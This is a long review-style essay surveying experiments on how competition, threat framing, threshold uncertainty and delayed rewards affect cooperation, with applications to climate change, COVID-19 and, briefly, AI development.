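A much larger set of experiments, reported in *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation* (Jordan, Jordan and Rand, 2017), found no advantage for rivals. An earlier paper, *Between-group competition and human cooperation* (Puurtinen and Mappes, 2009), had found that competition between groups radically increased cooperation within them. Jordan, Jordan and Rand noted that when two groups compete for a prize, the amount one group contributes sets a threshold that the other has to pass to win. One person's contribution may decide whether the group passes it, which gives even a selfish player some reason to contribute. The threshold alone might therefore explain the increase.

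Jordan and colleagues separated the two in four online experiments with 2,828 people. Each player belonged to a group of ten, started with 30 cents and decided once how much to contribute. The experimenters doubled the contributions and divided them equally. In some versions, each member could also win a prize of 10 cents:

- **Contest:** Two groups competed, and only the one that contributed more won the prize.
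- **Comparison:** A group won if it contributed more than another group had done earlier. The other group lost nothing.
- **Random benchmark:** A group won if it contributed more than a randomly chosen amount. No other group was involved.

The fourth experiment replaced the money prize with the title of "gold-star contributor". The figures below show the average percentage of their money that players contributed.

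| Version | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prize | 52 | 54 | 59 | 58 |
| Contest | 65 | 72 | 74 | 71 |
| Comparison | 70 | 75 | 69 | 72 |
| Random benchmark | Not included | 71 | 72 | 72 |

Every threshold raised contributions, and adding a rival did not raise them further. With all four experiments combined, Jordan and colleagues had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 4.84-point difference between the contest and the other two thresholds, if one existed. They calculated odds of about 18 to 1 in favour of no difference.

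The rivalry did change how players felt. Jordan and colleagues asked them how happy they would be if a member of their own group, or of another group, won or lost money in a future study. All three thresholds made players care more about their own group, about equally. Only the contest made them care less about outsiders. The rivalry thus produced some ill will and no extra cooperation, and that ill will is a disadvantage if people have to cooperate with the rival.

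Barclay and Benard speculate that the results differ because a sharp threshold resembles a high risk, at which the source of a threat no longer matters. In most of Jordan and colleagues' experiments, players knew roughly how much their group had to contribute, whereas players in some climate experiments must guess. Jordan and colleagues' players also stood to win a prize but not to lose what they already had, so their results are better evidence about competition than about danger. The two sets of results don't strictly contradict each other, because a true effect of three or four points would fall within Barclay and Benard's range of uncertainty, and Jordan and colleagues could have missed it.

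Majolo and Romero (2018), in a commentary on *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, criticize the attempt to separate rivals from thresholds. They argue that every competition in nature involves a threshold, because an animal has to outdo its opponent. A stag's antlers, for example, need to be larger than his competitors' antlers, not larger than some fixed size. They conclude that natural selection would have acted on rivals and thresholds together, so an experiment that separates them reveals little about evolution.

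This point is reasonable about the past but has less force for modern dangers, which can have a threshold without an enemy. For example, a flood defence is either high enough or not. Majolo and Romero themselves mention that an animal sleeping above a certain height in a tree is safe from large predators on the ground. If people respond to such thresholds as strongly as to rivals, then a danger without an enemy can also bring them together, whatever the origin of the response.

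### Who exaggerates a threat

Players in Barclay and Benard's game could pay to make the danger look larger or smaller, and they mostly paid to make it look larger. On balance, the sales leaders raised the announced risk in all 20 rounds, and their partners did so in 19. Although everyone was told that other players could alter the figure, people still contributed more when it was higher.

Barclay and Benard (2013), in *Who Cries Wolf, and When?*, had already studied this behaviour in three experiments at American universities. The game was nearly the same, but the instructions described the threat neutrally, without a rival or an economy. In the first experiment, with 66 people, high-ranking players spent 2.5 per cent of their money on exaggerating the threat, while low-ranking players spent 0.9 per cent. By spending about L$2 a round, a high-ranking player raised the apparent risk by 10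 percentage points, and his two partners together contributed about L$3.10 more in response. He got half of that back through the fund, his firm was a little safer, and his partners had less money left with which to take his position.

The second experiment tested whether competition for the position encouraged exaggeration or whether simply holding it was enough. Ninety-six people played 20 rounds in which they competed for the higher rank and 20 in which the computer assigned it at random. High-ranking players exaggerated more than their partners in both cases, but the difference was larger when they could lose their rank to a challenger:

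| | Rank assigned at random | Rank open to challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Money high-ranking players spent on exaggeration | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Money low-ranking players spent on exaggeration | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Average contribution to the fund | 50% | 38% |
| Rounds in which the group failed | 15% | 24% |

Barclay and Benard doubt that their players exaggerated the danger for the good of the group, as a leader might do to rouse people who would otherwise do too little. Exaggeration did not significantly improve the group's results, and a player who wanted to help could have put the money straight into the fund. The players who exaggerated most also tended to contribute least, although the evidence for this is weak.

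In the later experiment, high-ranking players exaggerated the threat more than their partners did only when it was a rival firm. When the threat was the economy, rank made no significant difference. This fits the popular idea that leaders invoke foreign enemies more readily than floods, but the difference in rank's effect between the two threats narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and players overall exaggerated both threats to about the same degree. The result also fits poorly with the earlier experiments, in which high-ranking players exaggerated a threat that had no description. To explain this, Barclay and Benard suggest that the earlier players may have assumed the threat came from another group, or that Americans and Canadians may differ.

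Critics often accuse politicians of inflating threats, but this is hard to prove because outsiders can't tell whether a leader believes his own warning. The game avoids this problem by recording both the true risk and what each player paid to distort it. However, the stakes were small, and players faced no consequences for being caught because all decisions were anonymous. A real leader who raises false alarms may lose people's trust, and they may then ignore a true warning.

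### A threat to the group or to each member

The way a threat is described can also change whether people see it as aimed at their group as a whole or at each individual. Weisel and Zultan studied this perceived target of threat in *Social Motives in Intergroup Conflict*, using the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, a game in which people help their own group by harming another.

In their version, two groups of three play, and each player starts with 140 units of money. A player can pay 50 units to contribute. Each member of his group, including himself, then gains 30 units, and each member of the other group loses 30. Contributing always leaves a player 20 units worse off, but his group gains 40 overall. If all six players contribute, the gains and losses cancel out, and each ends with 90 units because he has paid 50. If nobody contributes, everyone keeps 140. Goren and Bornstein point out that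 each group does best if all its members contribute, yet all the players are better off if nobody contributes than if everyone does.

To measure the effect of the conflict, researchers compare this game with a single-group prisoner's dilemma, which has the same costs and benefits within the group but in which contributions harm nobody. *Cooperation in intergroup and single-group social dilemmas* (Bornstein and Ben-Yossef, 1994) found that 54.7 per cent of players cooperated in the intergroup game and 27.2 per cent in the single-group game, according to the review in *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation* (Weisel and Zultan, 2021). Conflict thus doubled cooperation, even though cooperating harmed the other group.

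Jordan and colleagues' explanation does not cover this result because the intergroup game has no threshold. Each contribution changes everyone's earnings by the same amount, however many others contribute. Bornstein and Erev (1994) reviewed three experiments in *The Enhancing Effect of Intergroup Competition on Group Performance* and also concluded that competition increases cooperation partly by changing people's motivation, not only by changing the structure of the game. The effect may not last, though. When players played both games 40 times, they cooperated more in the intergroup game at first, but the difference disappeared as they gained experience.

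Weisel and Zultan had 444 people in Jena, Germany, each decide once whether to contribute in a conflict between two groups. The payoff rules were the same for all players, but were described in two ways. Some players saw the conflict as a comparison between groups, with a table showing what they would earn depending on how many more contributors their group had than the other. The rest read that each contribution would add 30 units for every member of the contributor's own group and take 30 from every member of the other. If a player and one groupmate contributed, and one member of the other group did too, the player's group was ahead by one and the table listed earnings of 120 units. The individual description leads to the same figure. A player had 140 units if nobody contributed and gave up 50 by contributing, so the earnings were 140 − 50 + 30 + 30 − 30 = 120.

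Weisel and Zultan added an asymmetric game to find out which part of a conflict affects people. One group, the attackers, could harm the other, the victims, but not vice versa. The table gives the percentage of players who contributed.

| Player's situation | Payoffs described by group | Payoffs described by individual |
|---|---|---|
| Single-group game, no conflict | 38.3 | 41.7 |
| Both groups can harm each other | 41.7 | 22.2 |
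| Victim: own group can only be harmed | 60.4 | 26.3 |
| Attacker: own group can only do harm | 37.5 | 43.9 |

When the threat was to the group, mutual conflict barely increased cooperation in the whole sample, and the small rise could be chance. Weisel and Zultan therefore did not replicate Bornstein and Ben-Yossef's result in that sample. But among pro-social players, whom they identified from 15 choices each player made about dividing money with another person, cooperation rose from 33 per cent without conflict to 55 per cent with it. When the threat was to individuals, conflict reduced cooperation. It fell from 61 to 31 per cent among pro-social players, and the decline in the whole sample was also statistically significant (p = 0.029).

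The increase among pro-social players is weaker evidence than the decrease. Weisel and Zultan had predicted it, but their estimate of how much more a pro-social disposition matters in mutual conflict is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Even without conflict, 33 per cent of pro-social players contributed under one description and 61 per cent under the other, so some of the reversal comes from these different starting points and not from the threat. Describing what a contribution does for each person seems to encourage generosity when nobody suffers but discourage it when somebody does.

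The asymmetric game provides clearer evidence. Among victims, 60.4 per cent contributed when the instructions described the threat as a threat to the group, and 26.3 per cent when they described it as a threat to individuals. The description made no significant difference among attackers, who faced no threat. Victims could not hurt the other group, so those who contributed were not retaliating. The finding suggests that people will help a threatened group even when they cannot strike back, as is the case with an earthquake or an epidemic. In this game, however, the danger still came from other people.

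The individual description made people less generous to groupmates who had done them no harm. Weisel and Zultan had not predicted this and call it a victim effect, meaning that people who feel personally exposed look after themselves. The effect needs confirmation because each version of the game had only about 50 to 60 players. A further experiment in *Perceptions of conflict* (Weisel and Zultan, 2021) gives some support. Players divided 10 tokens between themselves and the conflict. They gave 48 per cent to the conflict when the threat was to the group and 38 per cent when it was to the individual.

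Half of the groups in that experiment could discuss the decision by electronic chat, and independent judges rated the reasons they gave. Groups that talked more about helping one another cooperated more under both descriptions. Talk of harming or beating the other group was unrelated to cooperation. These players apparently cared more about protecting their own side than about defeating an enemy, which makes it more plausible that a danger without an enemy could also lead them to cooperate.

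### After disasters, shootings and attacks

Weisel and Zultan find a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Blood donations and volunteering rise during wars and after terrorist attacks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American public rallied behind President George W. Bush, but people with personal ties to the casualties were less likely to support him. Charitable giving in the United States generally increases after a mass shooting but decreases in the places directly affected. Local firms give more to charity after small disasters and less after major ones. In Vanuatu, people who had seen others' distress after the cyclone became more generous, but those who had lost property became less generous.

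Weisel and Zultan acknowledge that these are correlations with several possible explanations. A household or firm that has lost property has less to give. People mourning a victim of the September attacks may disapprove of the president because they think the government failed to prevent the attacks, and they may still be willing to help their neighbours. Lost wealth is a weaker explanation for the mass shooting results, since shootings leave most local people's incomes intact. But residents may be giving time or comfort to people they know, which charity records would miss.

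Natural disasters bear on Gilbert's argument because nobody intends them. Research that Weisel and Zultan review links them to more trust, a stronger sense of shared identity and greater willingness to help, at least at first. People can therefore cooperate without an enemy. But an earthquake or a cyclone is sudden and visible, so these cases don't show that people would respond in the same way to a slow or hidden danger. Communities also usually begin by protecting and supporting one another, but this help tends to fade as the effects drag on and people become disillusioned. Weisel and Zultan suggest that people come to see the disaster as a personal misfortune, although exhaustion and dwindling supplies could also explain the decline.

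Other evidence suggests that personal danger can increase generosity, as it seems to have among the Nyangatom of the border area. According to the Max Planck Institute's *How Parochialism and Altruism Shape Our Conflict Behavior*, research by Böhm and colleagues shows that people help their own group more if they have personally experienced violence or threats. Barclay and Benard's players, too, contributed about 7 percentage points more after a bankruptcy in the economy version, and the rival version did not differ significantly.

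These findings show that suffering harm does not always make people selfish. They can be reconciled with Weisel and Zultan's if people's responses depend on how they understand the harm. A herder whom raiders attack because of the group he belongs to may see the attack as aimed at the whole group, and a bankruptcy in the game hit all three partners at once. A family whose house was the only one to lose its roof has less reason to see its loss as shared. This explanation is possible but not established, because the field researchers did not vary how people understood what had happened to them.

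The distinction could matter for technological dangers that reach people one at a time. A worker who expects a machine to take his job may save money, retrain or compete harder with his colleagues, none of which helps anyone else. He may act differently if he sees the machine as a threat to everyone in his trade, and a union that wanted him to strike would have reason to describe it that way. But Weisel and Zultan's players faced other people and played for small sums, so their results give no direct evidence on how workers respond to a machine.

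## Climate games in which the danger is uncertain

The experiments on bankrupt firms and rival groups changed how a danger was described without changing the payoffs. Researchers who study cooperation on climate change have mostly varied the payoffs instead, especially how much difference one person's contribution makes, while keeping the description the same. If cooperation collapses when only the payoffs change, people could fail to act against a diffuse danger even without an evolved tendency to overlook it.

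### The collective-risk game

Much of this research uses the collective-risk game, a public goods game in which the group must reach a target or risk losing what its members kept. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) introduced it in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Six players receive €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account, and the group has to collect €120 in total, an average of €20 per player. If the group succeeds, the players keep what they have left, and the experimenters spend the €120 on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fails, the players lose what they have left with a probability they know from the start.

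| Chance of loss if the group misses the target | Expected earnings if everyone gives €20 | Expected earnings if nobody gives anything | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10 per cent risk, players who care only about money do better by keeping it, so the failure of those groups needs no psychological explanation. At 50 per cent, such players do equally well by keeping or contributing it. Everyone clearly loses by failing only when the risk is 90 per cent. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90 per cent version and then added unequal wealth. It stresses that about half of the original groups failed even at that risk.

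Those groups knew the target and had good reason to reach it, but the players could not discuss how much each would give. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, used a similar game in which players proposed a group target and pledged an amount before contributing. Nine groups out of ten reached $120, although the pledges were not binding. The danger was just as impersonal in this game, which suggests that many of Milinski and colleagues' groups had failed to coordinate. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also found that communication improved results in a related game, but it did not sway genuine free riders.

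### When nobody knows how much is enough

People who face a real hazard rarely know how much joint effort would prevent it. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) compared this threshold uncertainty with uncertainty about how large the loss would be. The 400 students who took part at the University of Magdeburg in Germany did not know that the experiment was about climate change. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore think the results apply equally to overfishing, antibiotic resistance and debris in orbit.

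The students played in groups of ten. Each had €11 to buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15, partly from a separate €20 that they could not spend on chips. Players first proposed a group total and pledged an amount of their own, then decided how many chips to buy. In games where the loss or the threshold was uncertain, a spinning wheel determined it afterwards.

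| What players knew beforehand | Average number of chips per group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 150, loss €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss between €10 and €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the loss did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold cut contributions by about half. Of the 20 groups that faced an uncertain threshold, 16 bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the other four had at most a 20 per cent chance.

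Players were also less likely to keep their pledges when the threshold was uncertain. When they knew the threshold, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and in each of the two groups that failed, a single player had broken a pledge. When the threshold was uncertain but the loss was not, 82 per cent bought fewer than they had pledged. These players had proposed a higher total than the others, 166 chips on average, but bought less than half of it. Someone who watched only their games would have seen people agree that the danger called for a large effort and then make a small one, which is the behaviour Gilbert's argument is meant to explain.

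### Why the last chip stops paying

The difference comes from how much one more chip benefits its buyer. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have bought 15 chips each, or 135 in total. If the tenth player also buys 15, his last chip costs €1, pays him back €0.05 and saves him from losing €15. Leaving aside the separate €20, he ends with €12.50 if he buys all 15 chips and €2.75 if he buys none. If the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, the last chip is still worth buying, because even the smallest loss is ten times its price.

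Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 100 to 200, and the group has bought 150 chips. One more chip raises the chance of escape from 50 to 51 per cent, which is worth 1 per cent of €15, or €0.15, to each player. Each player also receives €0.05 for the chip, so the buyer spends €1 to gain €0.20. The chip is worth €2 to the group of ten, but its buyer loses €0.80. If all ten players reason this way, they stop buying expensive chips, and the total cannot rise above the 100 that the cheap chips provide. Below 100, a chip does not change the odds, so even a cheap one costs €0.10 and returns only €0.05.

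The same reasoning shows how much uncertainty a group can bear. If the uncertain range is W chips wide, each chip within it reduces the risk by 1/W. An expensive chip pays for itself if

15/W + 0.05 ≥ 1, which means W ≤ 15/0.95, or about 15.8.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction with three more ranges, each centred on 150, and compared the results with those of the earlier experiment. For the known threshold, the second column gives the value of the chip that brings the total to 150.

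| Threshold | What a €1 chip is worth to its buyer | Average number of chips per group | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 154 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 117 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 113 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 77 | 0 of 10 |

In the 145 to 155 version, the six groups that were not certain to escape still had a chance of between 30 and 80 per cent. In the 140 to 160 version, no group had any chance, because the most any group bought was 139 chips. A threshold "between 140 and 160" would hardly feel much vaguer to a player than one "between 145 and 155", yet contributions fell sharply between the two versions, which is where they should fall according to the calculation. If people were simply bad at responding to vague dangers, one would expect contributions to decline more gradually.

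The calculation is less accurate in predicting how much people give. It predicts that selfish players will buy nothing once the range is too wide, but in the 100 to 200 version only 30 per cent bought nothing, while 36 per cent bought ten chips, the number available at the cheap price. Ten cheap chips cost a player €1 and paid the group €5, so many players were willing to be generous when it cost them little. They may not have been responding to the danger, since people also contribute in ordinary public goods games, which involve no danger.

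When the threshold for avoiding disaster is uncertain, the risk falls gradually as contributions rise instead of dropping suddenly at a known point. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, analyse any risk that declines as contributions rise, and conclude that the shape of the decline strongly affects whether cooperation is feasible. They also show that a population can arrive at the solutions through social learning as well as through evolution. Players can therefore end up behaving in line with the incentives without calculating them or having inherited a special response to danger.

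### Repeated play and early warnings

Barrett and Dannenberg's students played for money only once, after five practice rounds, whereas governments can watch what others do and adjust. Hurlstone and colleagues' game let players do this over ten rounds. The 240 participants in Australia played in groups of six, started with $40 each, and lost 90 per cent of their remaining money if their group contributed less than a threshold amount. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and some of these received an unexpected warning halfway through that narrowed the range.

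| Threshold | Average group contribution | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed halfway to $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed halfway to $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

Hurlstone and colleagues confirmed that threshold uncertainty makes disaster more likely, though the effect was weaker than in the one-shot game. They calculated almost the same chances, 100 and about 42 per cent, for an earlier experiment with the same rules by Dannenberg and others. The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. Its effect on the chance of escape could be due to luck, since each version had only ten groups.

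Groups that did not know the threshold still cooperated in this experiment. They gave $101 per group, whereas Hurlstone and colleagues' simplified model predicts about $11 from selfish players. In the same model, a group whose members cared only about their joint earnings would give about $107, close to what the actual groups gave. It would accept a 56 per cent chance of disaster, because preventing the loss for certain would take all the players' money. A disaster is therefore poor evidence that people failed to unite, since a perfectly united group would also have suffered one more often than not.

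The close match may be partly a coincidence. Contributions fell as the game went on, and players may have aimed for the middle of the range rather than calculating. After the narrow warning, groups proposed about $120, or $20 per player, which left a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Giving $22 each would have removed the risk, but only two groups in ten gave that much. This looks like the carelessness about future dangers that Gilbert describes, but incentives can also explain it, since the model predicts that self-interested players will stop at about $125, and the average was $124.

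An uncertain threshold may still be better than none. Hurlstone and colleagues cite another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which players cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold. People can also be unsure of the deadline for acting. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) studied that case in *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* and found, as the title indicates, that it affects how players respond to one another.

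### Rewards that come later

Gilbert's claim that people neglect distant dangers requires a different test, in which the danger stays the same but the rewards of preventing it come later. Jennifer Jacquet and colleagues ran one, which she describes in Edge's *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation*. Groups of six again had €40 per player and a target of €120. If they reached it, each player earned another €45. If they missed it, they had a 90 per cent chance of losing this bonus. Players kept whatever they had not contributed. The experimenters varied when the bonus arrived. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013) reports the results.

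| What happened to the bonus | Groups that reached the target | Average group contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to the players the next day | 7 of 10 | €108 |
| Paid to the players seven weeks later | 4 of 10 | €83 |
| Spent on planting oak trees | 0 of 11 | €57 |

The oak-tree condition had the most striking result, but it changed two things at once, delaying the benefit by decades and giving it to other people. Even a perfectly far-sighted player who cared only about his own earnings would have contributed nothing, because he had no bonus to gain. The players still gave €9.50 each on average, and one group reached €116. Jacquet points out that the players were anonymous and could neither punish one another nor earn a good reputation, so groups outside the laboratory might do better.

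The seven-week delay is better evidence for Gilbert. At any ordinary interest rate, giving €20 to secure €45 is a good bargain whether the money arrives tomorrow or in seven weeks. If the delay reduced contributions, either the players were impatient or they doubted that they or their partners would stick to the plan. But impatience for a reward is not quite the same as indifference to a threat. The difference between seven successes and four could also easily be chance, and Jacquet and colleagues found that this delay had a weaker effect than the oak trees.

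In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues designed a game in which players gained nothing personally by holding back. Five players, called a generation, shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If they took 50 or fewer altogether, the pool refilled for the next five players. If they took more, every later generation got nothing. There was an 80 per cent chance that another generation would follow, and its members had no way to repay or punish the people who had played before them.

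Sixty-eight per cent of players took no more than a fair share of 10 units. Yet only 4 of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation were still full, and none reached the fourth generation intact. In most groups, a minority of players had emptied the pool. If three players take 10 units each and two take 20, they remove 70 units, so the majority's restraint is not enough to save the pool.

Hauser and colleagues then let each generation vote. Every player proposed an amount, and all five received the median, or middle, proposal. In the example above, the median is 10, so the group takes 50 units and the pool refills. All 20 pools survived in every generation. The share of players who chose 10 or fewer also rose, to 88 per cent, probably in part because nobody had to fear that others would exploit their restraint. When the vote bound only three of the five players, pools survived much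 less often.

The people who stood to lose were strangers who had not yet played. The players faced no enemy and no sudden harm to themselves, yet most of them limited what they took. *Taking the well-being of future generations seriously* (2013) even reports that people cooperated more when their contributions went to a future group than when their own group shared them. The sums in such games are small, and Hauser and colleagues' players knew exactly how much they could take without doing damage. Their experiment therefore shows what a binding rule can do when the limit is known, which is an easier problem than the one Barrett and Dannenberg set their players.

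### Telling evolved cues from incentives

A computer program designed only to maximize its own earnings would behave much like Barrett and Dannenberg's players. It would buy 15 chips if the threshold was 150 and it predicted that the others would buy their share, but none if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. The program has no evolved threat response that a danger without a human enemy could fail to trigger. So when people agree that a danger is serious and then do too little about it, their inaction is not by itself evidence of evolutionary mismatch.

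The games also suggest that people can cooperate without an enemy or an outrage, since groups that knew the threshold usually succeeded without either. But Gilbert's cues may still matter. The experimenters made sure that everyone understood the danger, so no player could overlook it as people may overlook a warming climate. In most versions the loss was also near and sudden, coming all at once at the end of the session. Jacquet and colleagues varied the delay, but none of these experiments compared a sudden loss with a gradual one.

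A better test would vary the cue and the incentive in the same experiment. Some groups would read that an enemy would cause the €15 loss, and others that a storm would. Within each set, half the groups would know that the threshold was 150, and half only that it lay between 100 and 200. The enemy would have to behave exactly like the storm, since De Jaegher and Hoyer's model shows that an attacker who targets weak points changes the incentives. If groups with an uncertain threshold bought many more chips against the enemy than against the storm, incentives alone could not explain the difference. The test would need far more than ten groups per version, because the effect of a rival in Barclay and Benard's experiment was fairly small.

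Outside the laboratory, the most useful cases are those in which the payoffs change while the danger stays the same. If countries begin to cooperate once a treaty penalises those that stay out, even though the danger is still slow and faceless, incentives were the main obstacle. If they still hold back when they know that restraint has become the better choice for each of them, some form of blindness to the danger becomes more plausible.

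The two explanations also make different predictions about AI. Nobody knows how much caution would prevent a catastrophe, so a company that slows down may reduce the risk only slightly while bearing all the losses from doing so. On Gilbert's account, an AI system that visibly attacked people should do much to unite them. On the incentive account, even a frightening attack would do little to restrain developers unless it also showed how much restraint was needed or led governments to penalise recklessness.

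## Rival groups facing the same danger, from party politics to COVID-19

The players in the climate games were strangers with no quarrel between them, whereas the parties and countries that would have to cooperate against a technological danger often have a long history of conflict. A threat may make people help their own side without making them more willing to work with the other. Experiments on rival groups have had mixed results. The COVID-19 pandemic is a large real-world case of a danger that was deadly and immediate but did not come from an enemy.

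### Sorting people under a common threat

According to SPSP, many studies since the 1950s have found that hostile groups like each other more when they face a common enemy. In *Unite against*, Flade, Klar and Imhoff (2019) asked whether a common threat also changes how readily people sort others into groups in the first place. They used a memory test called "Who said what?", which Flade's doctoral thesis, *Unpacking the boxes we put people in* (2020), describes in detail.

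Participants follow a discussion among eight people, four from each of two groups. Forty-eight statements appear one at a time beside the speaker's face or name. Participants then take a surprise test in which they see the same statements mixed with 48 new ones and have to say who made each.

Participants' mistakes show whether they sorted the speakers by group. Suppose Fadi said that he loves his comfortable couch, and a participant has forgotten who said it. She may have remembered that the speaker was an Arab if she picks Ahmed, but probably didn't if she picks Gilad, a Jewish name. Three of the seven wrong names belong to the right group, so someone guessing at random would choose the right group in about 43 per cent of her mistakes. A statistical model allows for guessing and estimates how often people who have forgotten the speaker still remember the speaker's group. Participants can't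 easily give the answer they think the researchers want, because nobody asks them what they think of the groups.

| Participants | Speakers | Comparison topic | Common threat | Group remembered, comparison topic | Group remembered, common threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 183 Americans | Black and White faces | Daily life | Islamist terrorism | 35% | 14% |
| 144 Americans | Black and White faces | Racism | Islamist terrorism | 64% | 11% |
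| 101 people in Germany | Male and female names | Miscellaneous facts | Islamist terrorism | 53% | 25% |
| 168 Israelis | Jewish and Arab names | Everyday habits | Cancer | 32% | 9% |

In the first experiment, the statements about terrorism were less personal than those about daily life, so participants may have paid less attention to who was speaking, and they did remember individual speakers less well. For the second experiment, Flade and colleagues wrote matching pairs of statements that differed mainly in whether they mentioned Islamists or racists. But racism sets the two groups against each other, so the wide gap in that experiment probably reflects both more sorting in the racism version and less in the Islamist version. The German and Israeli experiments used neutral comparison topics and still found less sorting under threat.

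The Israeli experiment is the most demanding test, because its participants belonged to two communities in a long and violent conflict. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four topics. According to the thesis, participants remembered the speaker's group 56 per cent of the time when the topic was the conflict, 32 per cent when it was everyday habits, 26 per cent for student life and 9 per cent for cancer. The researchers chose cancer because they could think of no third party that threatened Jews and Arabs equally. SPSP's article suggests, contrary to these results, that participants sorted the speakers by group less even when the speakers discussed the conflict.

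Cancer is an asocial threat. It has no agent behind it, does not offend people's moral sense and usually develops slowly, yet it reduced sorting between two hostile communities. This suggests that rivals can move closer without a common enemy. The topic of student life, which the researchers included as a shared goal, did not significantly reduce sorting. However, its statements mostly described experiences students share rather than work they do together, so it was a weak test of shared goals.

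Across all 11 experiments in the research programme, a common threat reduced sorting by 0.38 standard deviations, a small to medium effect, but the results varied widely. In two of the unsuccessful experiments, researchers tried to create the threat before the discussion began, using an essay about terrorist attacks in one and a video about climate change in the other. Because the essay also failed, the video's failure doesn't show that climate change is the wrong kind of threat.

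People who sort others less by group don't necessarily cooperate with them more. A participant can forget whether an Arab or a Jew was speaking without giving up anything for either. Flade also points out that less sorting could make prejudice harder to reduce. Getting on well with a member of a rival group can improve someone's opinion of the other members only if she sees him as one of them.

### American partisans and a foreign enemy

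*An Online experiment during the 2020 US–Iran crisis* (Jahani, Gallagher and colleagues, 2022) measured behaviour between rivals more directly. The researchers recruited 1,670 Republicans and Democrats between October 2019 and January 2020 and randomly gave each person one of three Reuters articles. The first was about ancient drawings found in South Africa, the second about Fourth of July celebrations, and the third about Russia, Iran and China conspiring against American interests.

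Participants then estimated what percentage of recent immigrants had a college education, and earned more for a more accurate answer. Next they saw an estimate supposedly made by a member of the other party and could revise their own. This estimate really came from a computer program, which always gave a figure about 50 percentage points away from the participant's. If a participant first said 20 per cent, for example, the program gave about 70. The researchers measured how far participants revised their estimates towards the program's.

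Democrats moved about equally far whichever article they had read. Republicans who had read about the foreign enemies moved significantly less than those who had read about the drawings (p < 0.01). The article on the Fourth of July had no such effect, so a reminder of being American was not enough to make Republicans move less. Across all three articles, the tenth of Republicans who most strongly favoured their own party also moved less than other Republicans (p < 0.001).

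A second test came during the study, when US forces killed the Iranian general Qassim Suleimani on 3 January 2020 and many people feared a war. Republicans who took part afterwards moved less towards the supposed Democrat than those who had taken part before, whichever article they read (p < 0.01). This comparison is weaker than the first because nobody assigned people to take part before or after the killing. Other events also happened that month, including the opening of President Trump's impeachment trial in the Senate.

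Jahani and colleagues think a foreign threat can make people ask who really belongs to the nation. After reading about foreign enemies, Republicans identified more strongly as Americans but no more strongly with Democrats, while Democrats identified less strongly as Americans. In an earlier Pew survey, 36 per cent of Republicans called the Democratic Party a threat to the nation's well-being, and 27 per cent of Democrats said the same of the Republican Party. During the Iran crisis, prominent Republicans accused Democrats of mourning the general.

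Balance theory, which Flade discusses as one explanation of the common-enemy effect, can explain why a shared enemy unites some rivals but not others. The theory holds that the relations among three parties are stable if all three relations are friendly, or if one is friendly and two are hostile. If Republicans and Democrats both see Iran as an enemy, the pattern is stable when they are friends with each other. But if Republicans believe that Democrats sympathise with Iran, the pattern is stable when Republicans dislike both Democrats and Iran. A common enemy may therefore unite rivals only if each believes that the other opposes it too.

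In the sorting experiments, the speakers talked about the threat themselves, so participants could see that members of both groups were worried. In the American study, the supposed Democrat gave only a number, so Republicans could not tell what he thought about Iran. The rivalries also differ, since American parties argue about how to deal with Iran, while Jews and Arabs have no opposing policies on cancer. Both differences are possible explanations, and testing them would require an experiment that changed only the rival's attitude to the threat.

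Ignoring a stranger's estimate is also a mild form of non-cooperation. Participants might have had good reason to distrust a figure so far from their own, and immigration itself divides the parties. The study shows that a foreign threat can make some partisans less willing to learn from the other side, but not that they would refuse to join them in a common defence. Some scholars think the Soviet threat held back polarization in the United States during the Cold War. According to *United or Divided?*, a study of Israel's response to war, researchers have paid relatively little attention to how polarized societies react to wars and security crises.

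### Existing relations and scarce supplies

*Opposing and Promoting Effects* (2025), published in Social Psychological and Personality Science, notes that earlier work on common threats concentrated on features of the threat itself. It argues that the same threat can increase or reduce cooperation, depending on the relations groups already have. On this view, a list of trigger cues such as Gilbert's is incomplete even if every cue on it works, because a danger with all four features could still divide groups that distrust each other.

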